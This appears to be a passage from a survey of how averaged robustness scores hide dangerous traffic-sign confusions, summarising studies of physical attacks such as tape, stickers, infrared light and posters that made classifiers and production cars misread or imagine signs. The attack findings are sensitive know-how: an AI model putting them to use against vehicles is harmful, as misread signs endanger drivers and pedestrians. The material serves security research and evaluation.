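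The network ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but its scores on individual corruptions ranged from 57 for brightness changes to 89 for frosted-glass blur. The average can also hide a change in ranking. VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, had a better mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (81.6 against 84.7). It was clearly better in fog (69 against 78) but worse on glass blur (94 against 91). The right choice for a car therefore depends on the conditions it drives in, whereas mCE gives fog and image compression equal weight.

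A model's average accuracy can improve while its performance in one kind of weather gets much worse. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added random noise to a model's training images and tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Average accuracy over 15 corruptions rose from 77% to 83%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% on low-contrast images.

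Their explanation is that noise mainly disturbs fine detail, so training with it makes a model rely more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast change. Several of their tests support this, but the explanation is incomplete, because training with noise designed to change broad patterns as fog does reduced accuracy in fog.

Even two averages of the same results can rank models differently. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on adversarial examples, which raised its average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened its mCE from 100 to 108, with the normally trained model as the baseline instead of AlexNet. On brightness changes, the error rate rose from about 5% to 13%. This is a rise of only 8 percentage points in the plain average, but mCE divides the error rate by the baseline's, which gives 2.6. On one kind of noise, the error rate fell from 46% to 31%. This improvement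 affects the plain average more than the brightness result does, but it affects mCE less.

In the same study, a more varied mix of altered training images largely avoided these trade-offs, improving accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions and giving the best result on both averages. But neither average depends on which wrong answer the model gives, so a model that scores well in fog could still read some stop signs as speed limits of 80. Averages over the distance driven, which some official tests use, can also hide a short but dangerous error.

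### When an average is a fair guide

Accuracy ranks models correctly if they all make the same kinds of errors in the same proportions. Suppose every model's errors have the same breakdown as model A's: 10% are stop signs read as 80, 30% are 30 signs read as 80, and 60% are 80 signs read as 60. With the costs in the table, the average error then costs 16.6 for every model, so the model with fewer errors has the lower expected cost.

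Results from ImageNet give this condition some support. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) compared well-known classifiers from several years and found that the number of mistakes had fallen sharply while their severity had stayed about the same. The ImageNet organisers had earlier found that a measure of severity ranked the competition entries in the same order as two error rates that ignored severity, and from 2012 they used only one of those rates.

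But the comparison measured severity by how far apart two classes are in a tree of word meanings, which is a weak guide to harm on the road. It also used ordinary photographs, without attacks or added corruption.

Accuracy is also a fair guide when all errors are about equally harmful. If the worst error is at most r times as harmful as the mildest, a model that makes more than r times as many errors as another does more total harm, however its errors are distributed. Model B makes 1.5 times as many errors as A, so A is certainly the better choice if the worst error is less than 1.5 times as harmful as the mildest. That may be realistic among warning signs that call for similar behaviour, but not for a test that includes both stop signs and speed limits.

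If one model makes no more errors than another in any cell of the confusion matrix, its expected cost cannot be higher, whatever the costs are. An evaluator can check this without a cost matrix, but needs both models' confusion matrices.

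## Do models with similar averages differ on dangerous confusions?

Trained classifiers, like the invented Models A and B above, can have similar overall scores but differ in their dangerous errors. The most direct evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained at least 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers and measured how well each resisted a particular group of confusions.

### Group-based robustness

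Group-based robustness is a model's resistance to attacks that make it mistake any of a set of source classes for any of a set of target classes. Lin and colleagues apply it to the attacker described earlier, who wants to make cars slow down suddenly. The source classes are speed-limit signs and signs that end a restriction. The targets are again three signs that require drivers to stop and any speed limit that is at most half the true one. Of the 42 possible wrong answers, three are therefore dangerous for a 20 km/h sign and seven for a 120 km/h sign.

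In symbols, S is the set of source classes and T(s) is the set of dangerous targets for a sign of class s. The attacker gets an image x of a sign from S and has to produce an image x′ that meets two conditions:

- x′ is close enough to x (for example, no pixel value differs by more than 8/255);
- the classifier's answer for x′ is in T(s).

Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker fails. If the attacker succeeds on 30 of 100 speed-limit images, robustness is 70%. An image that the classifier already misreads dangerously counts as a success for the attacker, because the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged (x′ = x).

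Untargeted and targeted robustness are special cases of this definition. For untargeted robustness, S contains every class and T(s) contains every class except s. For targeted robustness, T(s) contains a single class. One misreading is enough with road signs, but the full definition also covers attacks that need several at once, such as when burglars must pass as three different bank employees to open a vault.

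If the attacks find every possible error, group-based robustness can't be lower than untargeted robustness on the same images, because the dangerous answers are only some of the wrong ones. A model that resists every attack on 60% of speed-limit images therefore has group-based robustness between 60% and 100%. Untargeted robustness doesn't show where in that range the model falls.

### A thousand similar models

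Because attacks nearly always succeed against classifiers with no special training, Lin and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. They trained 100 copies of each of five network architectures under each of two limits on the perturbation: 8/255 for the change in any single pixel value, and 0.5 for the combined change over the whole image (the L2 norm). They trained all copies of an architecture on the same images in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

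The researchers then attacked each model with Auto-PGD, a strong form of projected gradient descent, trying every dangerous target for each image. Within each combination of architecture and limit, they calculated how closely group-based robustness tracked accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. The correlation coefficients, which can range from −1 to 1, were between −0.4 and 0.4 for all combinations according to the text, but only for most according to a caption. Even a correlation of 0.4 means a straight-line relationship accounts for only 16% of the variation (0.4²).

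In most combinations, group-based robustness also varied more between copies than the other measures did. So a developer who trains several copies of a model and keeps the one with the best average learns little about how well that copy will resist this attacker.

The result covers only misreadings that slow the car down. It leaves out stop signs and 30 signs misread as 80, the two errors with the highest values in the cost matrix above. A model could have a group-based robustness of 100% in this test and still read every attacked 30 sign as 80.

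### What a weak correlation can prove

Because the copies were so alike, their average scores had little room to differ, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Consider an invented population in which each model's group-based robustness equals its untargeted robustness plus a fixed amount and a random deviation. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the correlation is

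r = σ / √(σ² + 4²),

where σ is the standard deviation of untargeted robustness among the models. For near-identical models with σ = 1, r is 0.24. For a mix of weak and strong models with σ = 10, r is 0.93. The relationship between the two measures is the same in both cases, but only the varied population makes it easy to see.

The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that the usual scores are a poor guide to this group of confusions among models with the same design and training. Averages may still be informative across very different models, because a large gain in untargeted robustness may well bring a gain in group-based robustness too. Lin and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single architecture and limit, so researchers would need to compare models that range from weak to strong to test this.

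They also tested face recognition and ImageNet classifiers, this time varying the confusions instead of the starting weights. For each model they drew 75 random pairs of source and target groups, with 10 to 50 classes in each group. Group-based robustness varied widely across the pairs, and the model's untargeted or targeted robustness sometimes fell outside the range of these values. One model can be strong against some confusions and weak against others. Since the groups were random, this doesn't show whether the confusions a model is weak against tend to be harmful.

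### Why untargeted attacks undercount

An untargeted attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier gives an image of an 80 sign a score of 9 for "80", 7 for "60", 6 for "30" and less than 3 for everything else. The easiest way to cause an error is to raise "60" above "80", so the attack will probably end there, even if a different perturbation of the same size could have given "30" the highest score.

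Over many images, the undercount can be large. If an untargeted attack turns 40 of 100 such signs into "60" or "100" and 5 into "30", the confusion matrix shows 5 dangerous errors. The number of signs an attacker could turn into a dangerous label may be from 5 to 45, or higher if a better attack could fool the model on images where this one failed. An evaluator can narrow this range only by running attacks that target the dangerous labels.

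Untargeted attacks tend to produce the same few confusions. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. Most of the errors fell in a few cells of the averaged confusion matrix. They were mainly mix-ups, in both directions, within pairs such as cat and dog or car and truck. Some pairs, such as plane and ship, are more alike in background than in shape.

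The models also tended to fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 test images, the 17 most robust models all resisted the attack on 3,319 and all failed on 2,471.

This clustering could arise because the models separate some classes poorly or because the attack keeps pushing images toward the easiest wrong answers. Schwinn and colleagues argue that the narrow choice of targets limits the attack. They designed a new attack that rescales the model's scores and, to explore more wrong answers, adds random noise to them at each step. It broke more images than the best existing alternative on all 19 models. The gain was 13.8 percentage points on one model but at most 2.3 on the others, so the older attacks had already found most of the images that could be broken. But this comparison counts errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how many dangerous answers the older attacks missed on images they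 had already broken.

### Three ways to attack a dangerous set

Lin and colleagues compared three ways to count dangerous confusions: running a separate targeted attack for each dangerous sign, targeting one dangerous sign picked at random, and targeting the whole set at once.

A targeted attack needs a loss, a number that measures how far it is from success. For one target t, they use

loss = Σ max(0, Zᵢ + δ − Zₜ), summed over the other classes i,

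where Z is the classifier's score for a class and δ is a tiny positive number. The loss reaches zero when t has the highest score. To attack a whole set T, they replace Zₜ with the highest score of any class in T and sum only over classes outside T. In the example above, "30" is the leading dangerous sign with a score of 6. The loss is (9 − 6) + (7 − 6) = 4, ignoring δ, because "30" has to overtake both "80" and "60". If "stop" later takes the lead among the dangerous signs, the attack switches to it. (A second version of the loss combines all the dangerous targets instead of following the leader.)

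The times below are for a batch of 512 sign images and seven dangerous targets, using the ResNet architecture under the 8/255 limit. The success rates cover all the architectures and both limits.

| Attack | Targeted runs per image | Time per batch | How often it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous target in turn | 7 | 17.0 s | Usually most often |
| One dangerous target at random | 1 | 2.4 s | Least often |
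| The whole set at once | 1 | 2.2–2.4 s | 0.62 to 1.04 times as often as trying every target; 1.04 to 2.56 times as often as one at random |

Attacking the whole set is better than attacking one random target, since it takes about the same time and always succeeds more often. But it can still miss many errors. If trying every target fools the model on 30% of the images, a set-wide attack at the low end of the range fools it on only 18.6%, so the evaluator would report a group-based robustness of 81.4% instead of 70%.

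The time saved matters most when an attack has to run repeatedly, as in training. The saving is small for a final evaluation, because at 17 seconds a batch, trying seven targets on all 12,630 GTSRB test images would take about seven minutes on the graphics card Lin and colleagues used. The set-wide attack also sometimes succeeded slightly more often than the exhaustive one, so an evaluation could run both and count an image as vulnerable if either succeeds.

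### Training against the dangerous set

The quick attack let Lin and colleagues build a defence against one group of confusions. Their version of adversarial training only teaches a model to avoid the dangerous answers, whereas the standard version teaches it to give the right answer on every attacked image.

Each training batch has two parts. The model learns to classify unaltered images from all the classes in the usual way. It also sees attacked images from the source classes, and on these the loss is

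κ × Σ max(0, Zₜ + δ − the highest score outside T), summed over the dangerous targets t,

where κ sets how much this part counts. An attacked 80 sign that comes out as "70" adds nothing to the loss, while one that comes out as "30" does.

A classifier could resist this attacker by never labeling a sign "stop", but it would then be useless on the road. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on unaltered images, overall and for the signs an attacker might imitate. They trained one ResNet with 50 iterations of ordinary adversarial training and 50 iterations of their own method, and compared it with the 100 ordinary ResNet copies. After one iteration of the new method, its overall accuracy and group-based robustness had risen, while its accuracy on the imitated signs was about the same. Its group-based robustness remained higher than that of every ordinary copy for the rest of the training.

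The comparison is between 100 models and a single defended one. Starting weights alone had caused large differences in group-based robustness, so several defended models with different starting weights would have made the result more convincing. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 3.52 times, comes from face recognition, not road signs. In that experiment, robustness rose from 0.25 to 0.89 for one choice of burglars and bank staff, but only from 0.84 to 0.97 for another that was already hard to attack.

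The defence also depends on the list of dangerous targets. No GTSRB speed limit is half of 30 or less, so the only dangerous answers listed for a 30 sign are the three that demand a stop. If the model reads an attacked 30 sign as "80", the loss is zero. A carmaker that used this training with only the slow-down list would leave its cars open to this confusion, which is one of the worst. Cost-sensitive training, which gives each confusion its own penalty, can address both dangerous slowing and dangerous speeding.

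### Weak classes

Differences in accuracy between classes are a coarser sign of the same problem, and researchers have studied them for longer. Shah and colleagues cite a report by Benz and colleagues that a model's accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, Xu and colleagues (2021) called this a problem of "robust fairness" and proposed giving weak classes more weight in training.

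*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes two established approaches to making robustness more even across classes. Class-weighted training multiplies each class's average loss under attack by a weight. The weights add up to 1, and harder classes get larger ones. Worst-class training concentrates on whichever class is currently weakest. Both are meant to make better use of a model's limited capacity.

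*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead adds a penalty based on the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. In a matrix that contains only errors, the norm is higher when the errors are concentrated. Ten errors in one cell give a norm of 10, while ten spread evenly over the six error cells of a three-class matrix give about 3.3. The paper reports better robustness for the weakest class than with standard adversarial training or stronger recent models.

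These methods respond to how hard a class is, but a hard class is not necessarily dangerous. For example, the model may mostly mistake one warning sign for a similar one.

Shah and colleagues (2026) report results for models with nearly equal averages but different weak spots. The CIFAR-10 model mentioned earlier scores 0.49 overall and 0.22 on cats, while another model scores 0.48 overall and 0.29 on cats. The guaranteed margin of error for each class score is about 0.07, as large as the gap on cats, so the example is suggestive at best.

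Shah and colleagues have firmer evidence on which classes are weak. Of their 17 CIFAR-10 models, 13 were weakest on cats and the other four on dogs, although the models' training differed. They attribute this to the images themselves, since cats and dogs look alike. If the same is true of signs, an evaluator could predict many weak spots, even though exact error rates differ between models.

### Ranking vulnerable pairs

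Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg (2021), in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, made such predictions for pairs of signs. GTSRB has 43 classes, so there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions. They ranked them all using only a trained classifier and its training images.

For each class, they collected the scores that the classifier gave to its images and fitted a bell-shaped distribution in 43 dimensions, one for each score. They then measured how far apart the distributions of each two classes were, using a standard measure called the Bhattacharyya distance. The vulnerability of a confusion is

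v = 1 − d / d_max,

where d is the distance between the two classes and d_max is the largest distance between any two. A value near 1 means that the classifier gives similar scores to both signs. The top quarter of the 1,806 confusions count as highly vulnerable, the bottom quarter as having low vulnerability, and the rest as moderate.

On 10,000 test images, the classifier made 388 errors. Of these, 284 were in the top quarter of the ranking, 103 in the middle half and 1 in the bottom quarter. If errors had fallen evenly across the confusions, the top quarter would have had about 97. The ranking also held when the researchers changed the brightness or contrast of the images, blurred them or added noise. With noise, 564 of 788 errors were in the top quarter. The researchers did not test the ranking against attacks.

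They also tried to catch the errors with extra classifiers that separately judged a sign's shape, its colours and its exact class among signs of the same type. When these disagreed with the main classifier, the system gave no answer. This happened for 5.61% of the images, and the error rate among the rest fell from 3.88% to 0.69%.

That average again hides a difference between confusions. The checks caught 94% of the moderately vulnerable errors but only 79% of the highly vulnerable ones. Of the 65 errors that remained, 59 were in the top quarter. Shape and colour can help distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but not a 30 sign from an 80 sign, because both are round and white with a red border.

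The ranking estimates how likely a confusion is, and an evaluator still has to add how much harm it would do. Because the distance is the same in both directions, 30 read as 80 and 80 read as 30 always get the same rank. Schwinn and colleagues found largely symmetric errors, which suggests that this simplification may be tolerable for estimating frequency, but it is a poor one for estimating harm.

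Lin and colleagues rank confusions by direction, so mistaking class A for class B is counted separately from mistaking B for A. They run targeted attacks on a separate set of images and record how often the model mistakes each source class for each target class. In their face recognition test, an attacker who tried the most promising pairs first needed 13% to 60% as many attempts as one who chose pairs at random. An evaluator could use the same method to decide which dangerous sign confusions to test most thoroughly, though it takes far more computation than comparing scores.

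### Small objects under attack

When a model has to label a whole scene, an average can hide errors on small objects, as Halmosi and colleagues found in the tests described above. The choice of average can also change how two models compare. The researchers ran ten attacks on each image and kept the most damaging result. Two of the models they tested on the same set of everyday photographs had these scores under attack:

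| Model | Pixels labelled correctly | Overlap, pooled over all images | Overlap, averaged per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-AT-Small | 70.57% | 32.66% | 12.89% |
| SegPGD-AT-100 (PSPNet version) | 46.15% | 5.88% | 13.31% |

SEA-AT-Small scores more than five times as high as the other model on pooled overlap, but the two are about equal on the per-image average, which gives small objects more influence.

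Background also inflates the scores, because it makes up 74% of the pixels. When it is excluded, the share of pixels labelled correctly falls from 70.57% to 55.50% for SEA-AT-Small and from 46.15% to 9.06% for SegPGD-AT-100. A road scene is likewise mostly road, sky and buildings.

Missing a distant sign does harm only if the model is still missing it when the car has to act, so an evaluator would need to score models by the sign's distance as well as its class.

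## Can a sign be made to read as a chosen other sign?

Yes, it can in laboratory tests. Researchers have altered physical stop signs so that a classifier reads them as speed limit signs from many positions and from a moving car. How often this works depends heavily on the model. Some published success rates count any wrong answer as a success, so they are hard to use for estimating harm.

It is harder to cause a misreading by altering a physical sign than by the digital attacks described so far, because the same alteration has to work at every distance and angle as the car approaches, and in any lighting.

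### A stop sign read as "Speed Limit 45"

The best-known early tests are in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team attacked two classifiers it had trained itself. LISA-CNN, a small network, was trained to recognize the 17 most common signs in LISA, a set of American sign images, and classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German benchmark, with American stop signs replacing the German ones because the team had no German stop sign to experiment on. It scored 95.7%, about the same as the simple statistical classifier in the 2011 competition.

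The researchers had full access to both networks, and all their attacks were targeted, meaning that each aimed to make a network read the sign as a chosen other sign. They tested a printed poster of an altered stop sign, and real stop signs with stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art. First they photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). They used angles of up to 60 degrees at the shortest distance, but only a head-on view at the three longest. Then they filmed some of the signs from a car that approached from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

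For LISA-CNN, the chosen sign was "Speed Limit 45" (about 72 km/h). The poster produced this reading from all 15 positions and in every sampled frame of the drive. The art stickers produced it from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the frames, and the graffiti stickers produced it from 10 positions. For GTSRB-CNN, the chosen sign was an 80 km/h limit, and art stickers produced that reading from 12 positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

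Eykholt and colleagues expect a car to take a majority vote over several frames, so the share of frames misread differs from the chance that the car gets the sign wrong. A wrong reading in 84.8% of frames would almost certainly win the vote, while a wrong reading in 30% of frames might have no effect.

### One altered sign, three wrong answers

The team also altered a right-turn warning sign to try to make LISA-CNN classify it as a stop sign. The classifier got it wrong from all 15 positions, labelling it "Stop" 11 times, "Added Lane" three times and "Yield" once. The attack therefore succeeded 11 times out of 15 if only "Stop" counts, and all 15 times if any wrong label counts.

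| What counts as success | Positions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong sign | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop or yield | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Stop only | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Added lane only | 3 of 15 | 20% |

Eykholt and colleagues report 73%, the rate for their chosen target. The other rates describe the same photographs equally well, but they are relevant to different harms. A car that takes the sign for a stop sign may brake where the driver behind expects it to keep moving. A car that takes it for an added-lane sign has no reason to brake, but its driver loses the warning of the turn. A definition of "attack success" needs to specify the true sign and which wrong answers count, and the most useful report gives the number of times each wrong answer occurred.

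For a stop sign, the rate of any wrong answer often measures the danger better than the rate of one chosen wrong answer. The art stickers failed to make GTSRB-CNN report a speed limit of 80 from three positions. It still reported "Stop" from two of them, but from the third it reported "Keep Right", which loses the instruction to stop just as a speed limit does. For speed limit signs, the rate of any wrong answer is a poor measure of danger because it also counts nearly harmless mix-ups.

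The difference grew when the researchers changed how they cropped the images. In the main tests they had cropped each sign by hand, to match the images used to design the attack. With partly random crops, the art stickers produced the chosen speed limit less often, in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. But they still caused a wrong answer of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, so GTSRB-CNN no longer recognised the stop sign at all. The lower rates for the chosen speed limit therefore don't show that untidy cropping protects a car.

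### From cropped signs to whole scenes

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) replaced hand cropping with a detector that looks for circular signs in each video frame, crops them and passes them to a classifier. Every attack has a chosen target. Some attacks start from a real traffic sign, and others start from a logo or an invented sign, which would make the car report a traffic sign where there is none. Sitawarin and colleagues report success rates above 90% for both kinds in drive-by tests.

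Their system also discards any answer with a low confidence score, which can change the type of error. In the right-turn test, LISA-CNN's winning scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. If a car ignored every score below 0.5, it would accept only one of the 15 wrong readings and report nothing from the other 14 positions, so it would mostly miss the sign instead of braking for it. The stop-sign poster would still be read as "Speed Limit 45" from every position, because its lowest score for that reading was 0.57.

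Eykholt and colleagues altered only two kinds of road sign, so their results cannot show how easily a 30 speed-limit sign can be made to read as an 80. LISA-CNN was also a weak classifier with few signs to choose from, so a production system might behave differently.

Researchers disagreed most sharply about detectors. In *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu and colleagues argued that altered signs were not a practical threat. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Lu's team tested altered road signs against detectors and found that the attacks failed. Tests on detectors matter because a car's detector processes images in which a sign's size and background keep changing, rather than neat crops.

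Eykholt and colleagues replied that their paper was about classifiers, and that an improved version of their attack had succeeded against YOLO, a widely used detector that needs no cropping. Lu and some of the same co-authors also released *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that year. These results and the more recent tests below contradict the broad claim that detectors are immune. The narrower concern still applies, since an attack's success against a detector can fall sharply with distance.

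### The usual models are easy targets

Later researchers kept using the two networks from 2017, so many published attacks share weaknesses as evidence. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and a third standard design with five general-purpose image networks. They trained all eight on both the American and the German signs, then digitally attacked a stop sign and a 30 sign, choosing the target each time.

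They conclude that the standard designs are much easier to attack. On the American data, a subtle attack made LISA-CNN classify the stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The same attack made ResNet18, one of the general networks, misclassify it the same way with only 31% confidence, and the attack failed on two others. But a more visible attack raised ResNet18's confidence in the wrong label to 89%, so a different design does not guarantee safety. The comparison also uses very few signs.

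The team then printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the three standard designs this way, so the results cannot confirm that general networks resist printed signs. The results show how much the training data matters. The subtle attack succeeded in 100% of cases against the LISA-CNN design trained on American signs, but in only 1.7% against the same design trained on German signs. Against GTSRB-CNN trained on German signs, the subtle and visible attacks succeeded in 2.7% and 4.6% of cases. Eykholt and colleagues had reached 87.5% in their drive-by test against a network also called GTSRB-CNN, though with a different attack and different training images.

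### Braking, speeding and ignoring a stop

In a newer study, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected light that some cameras can see but people cannot onto road signs. They presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. Three of their five attacks had a specific target, chosen for what it would make the car do: a lower speed limit, a higher one, or a speed limit in place of a stop sign. The fourth aimed for any misreading, and the fifth tried to stop a detector from finding the sign.

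The outdoor tests with a stationary camera used ten light patterns for each attack, so 80% in the table means eight patterns out of ten. The rates for a moving car are percentages of the video frames recorded from 30 metres away until the car passed the sign.

| Intended error | Type of attack | Stationary camera | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | Targeted | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
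| Speed limit read as a higher one | Targeted | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop read as a speed limit | Targeted | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any other sign reported | Untargeted | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not found | Hiding | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The untargeted attack did worse than some targeted ones, even though every targeted success is also a wrong answer. This could happen because the researchers made separate patterns for each attack and chose a sign for each, so the rows don't compare the same images. In simulations with many more German signs, stop signs were the hardest to turn into a chosen sign. At best, the attack turned them into a chosen speed limit in 76% of cases, compared with 96% for speed limits lowered to 20 and nearly 100% for speed limits raised to 120.

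Indoors, average success was above 90% at almost every camera position, from 4 to 9 metres from the sign and at three distances to the side. Brightness mattered much more than position. In the simulations, success at making a German stop sign read as a speed limit fell from 73% at 1,000 lux, the level in the outdoor tests, to 15% at 4,000 lux. Another team measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. The attack is therefore a greater concern at dusk, at night or in deep shade than in full daylight.

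The attack also needs a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many cars have such cameras, but they attacked only open models and no carmaker's system. Their main classifiers were again the two standard designs. In simulation, they also attacked three larger modern networks and caused some wrong answer in about 97% of cases, so size alone did not protect a model. That test had no chosen target, so it doesn't show how often those networks would mistake a stop sign for a speed limit.

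### Making a car see a sign that isn't there

An attacker can also cause a false detection without altering a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method for making posters that look like street art or advertising but that a detector identifies as a chosen sign. The main target signs were a stop sign and a 5 km/h limit, either of which could make a car brake on a fast road.

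The team filmed the posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. The detector reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The 5 km/h poster worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The stop poster's success rate fell from 85.4% in sun to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

Distance affected some detectors much more than others. In sunlight and from straight ahead, the stop poster fooled the Faster R-CNN detector in every frame at every distance. It fooled YOLO v4 in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. YOLO v4's average over the whole approach, 64%, hides this difference, which affects the harm because a car that first detects a phantom stop sign at close range may pass it before it can react. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs. It never stopped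 for posters made with earlier methods, and Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to those posters' shorter range.

They also drove two production cars past posters that imitated a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign, and the cars displayed the chosen sign in 97% of passes. This result is based on the cars' displays, so it does not show that either car would have braked. People were harder to fool, with 21% of 121 volunteers thinking the images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

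### A high success rate with no chosen target

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, altered only the edges of signs, leaving the number or symbol intact for human drivers. They used Chinese signs and counted any wrong answer as a success. In photographs of printed signs, the attack succeeded 78.3% of the time against the network it was designed for and 43% to 52% of the time against three others. They did not test a production system.

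The photographs were taken from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and the attack succeeded less often as the distance grew. The signs were printed on A4 paper, which is 21 cm wide. At 1.5 metres, a sign of that width looks as large as a 60 cm road sign at about 4.3 metres, so even the longest distance corresponds to a car that has almost reached the sign. The attack was also untargeted, so its success rate gives little information about harm.

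The table lists the main physical tests by the confusion they measured.

| Study | True sign and reported sign | Condition | Result | What it can show about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stop → 45 mph | Poster, LISA-CNN, 1.5–12 m and drive-by | 100% in both | A missed stop with a reason to speed up, on a weak classifier with hand-cropped images |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stop → 80 km/h | Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN, same distances | 80% of positions, 87.5% of frames | The same danger on a second classifier |
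| Eykholt and colleagues | Right turn → stop | Poster, LISA-CNN, 1.5–12 m | 73%, or 100% for any wrong sign | Needless braking in most positions, a lost warning in others |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Signs and logos → chosen sign | Drive-by with automatic detection | Above 90% | Chosen errors without hand cropping; the harm depends on the target |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Stop → chosen other sign | Printed signs, moving camera, three designs | 0–100% | The danger varies with the network and its training data |
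| Zimmer and colleagues | Stop → speed limit | Infrared light, car at 30 km/h | 84.5% of frames | A missed stop in dim light, if the camera has no infrared filter |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Speed limit → higher limit | Infrared light, car at 30 km/h | 90.0% of frames | Speeding, under the same conditions |
| Ma and colleagues | No sign → stop or 5 km/h | Posters outdoors, 0–30 m | 83.3% of frames | Needless braking, if the car acts on the reading |
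| Ji and colleagues | 53 kinds of sign → any other | A4 prints, 0.5–1.5 m | 78.3%; 43–52% on other networks | Very little, because the rate combines harmless and dangerous errors |

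## What happens when a real car misreads a sign?

Often nothing happens, because a later part of the system or the driver corrects the error in time. But a car can keep a wrong reading long after passing the sign, or read a sign correctly and then follow a different speed limit.

### From a reading to the car's motion

Suppose a car reads a 30 sign as 80. If the error lasts for only one frame, the readings from other frames will usually outvote it. If the wrong reading wins the vote, the car stores 80 as the limit, because a speed limit still applies after the sign has left the camera's view. The car then keeps that limit until another sign or the map replaces it.

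The planner uses the limit to set a target speed, which the car takes time to reach. At a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s², a car needs about seven seconds to go from 30 to 80 km/h. If the system corrects the limit after one second, the car has gained only about 7 km/h. The planner may also slow the car for a bend or a pedestrian, whatever limit it has stored.

A stop sign allows less time for correction. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop. If it doesn't read the sign correctly until it is 20 metres away, it has to brake hard.

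The driver is the last check on a misread sign, and Tesla's manual tells drivers not to rely solely on the system to determine their speed, according to GoAuto (2026). InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* describes a small question mark that appears on top of the limit in European Teslas when the system's reading is uncertain. If a wrong limit appears without that mark, the display gives the driver no reason to doubt it.

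### Two early tests

In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee showed that a misread sign could make a car speed up. They stuck a strip of black tape about 5 cm long on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph (137 km/h). When a tester switched on adaptive cruise control, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate, and the tester braked.

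This is the same kind of error as reading 30 as 80, and neither the map nor the planner stopped it. But it involved one old camera model. A newer Mobileye camera that McAfee tested did not make the mistake, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye cameras in new cars.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector. For the paper, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University simulated the whole driving system, including tracking and control of the car. None of the published attacks they tested made the car run the stop sign, even though the attacks had fooled detectors in individual images.

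The researchers attributed this partly to how earlier teams had designed their attacks. Those teams had not matched the sizes at which a sign appears during a real approach, or considered when the car has to brake. A redesigned attack raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The 2023 study, which did not test production cars, showed that fooling a detector doesn't guarantee an effect on driving, but that an attacker who plans for the whole system can do much better.

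### Published attacks on four production cars

Much of the same team then tested cars on sale in the United States. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) presented the results, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not reveal which one they left out.

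The researchers call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised stop and speed-limit signs, and C3 and C4 recognised only speed-limit signs. Using a stop sign and a 25 mph (40 km/h) sign gave five combinations of car and sign to test.

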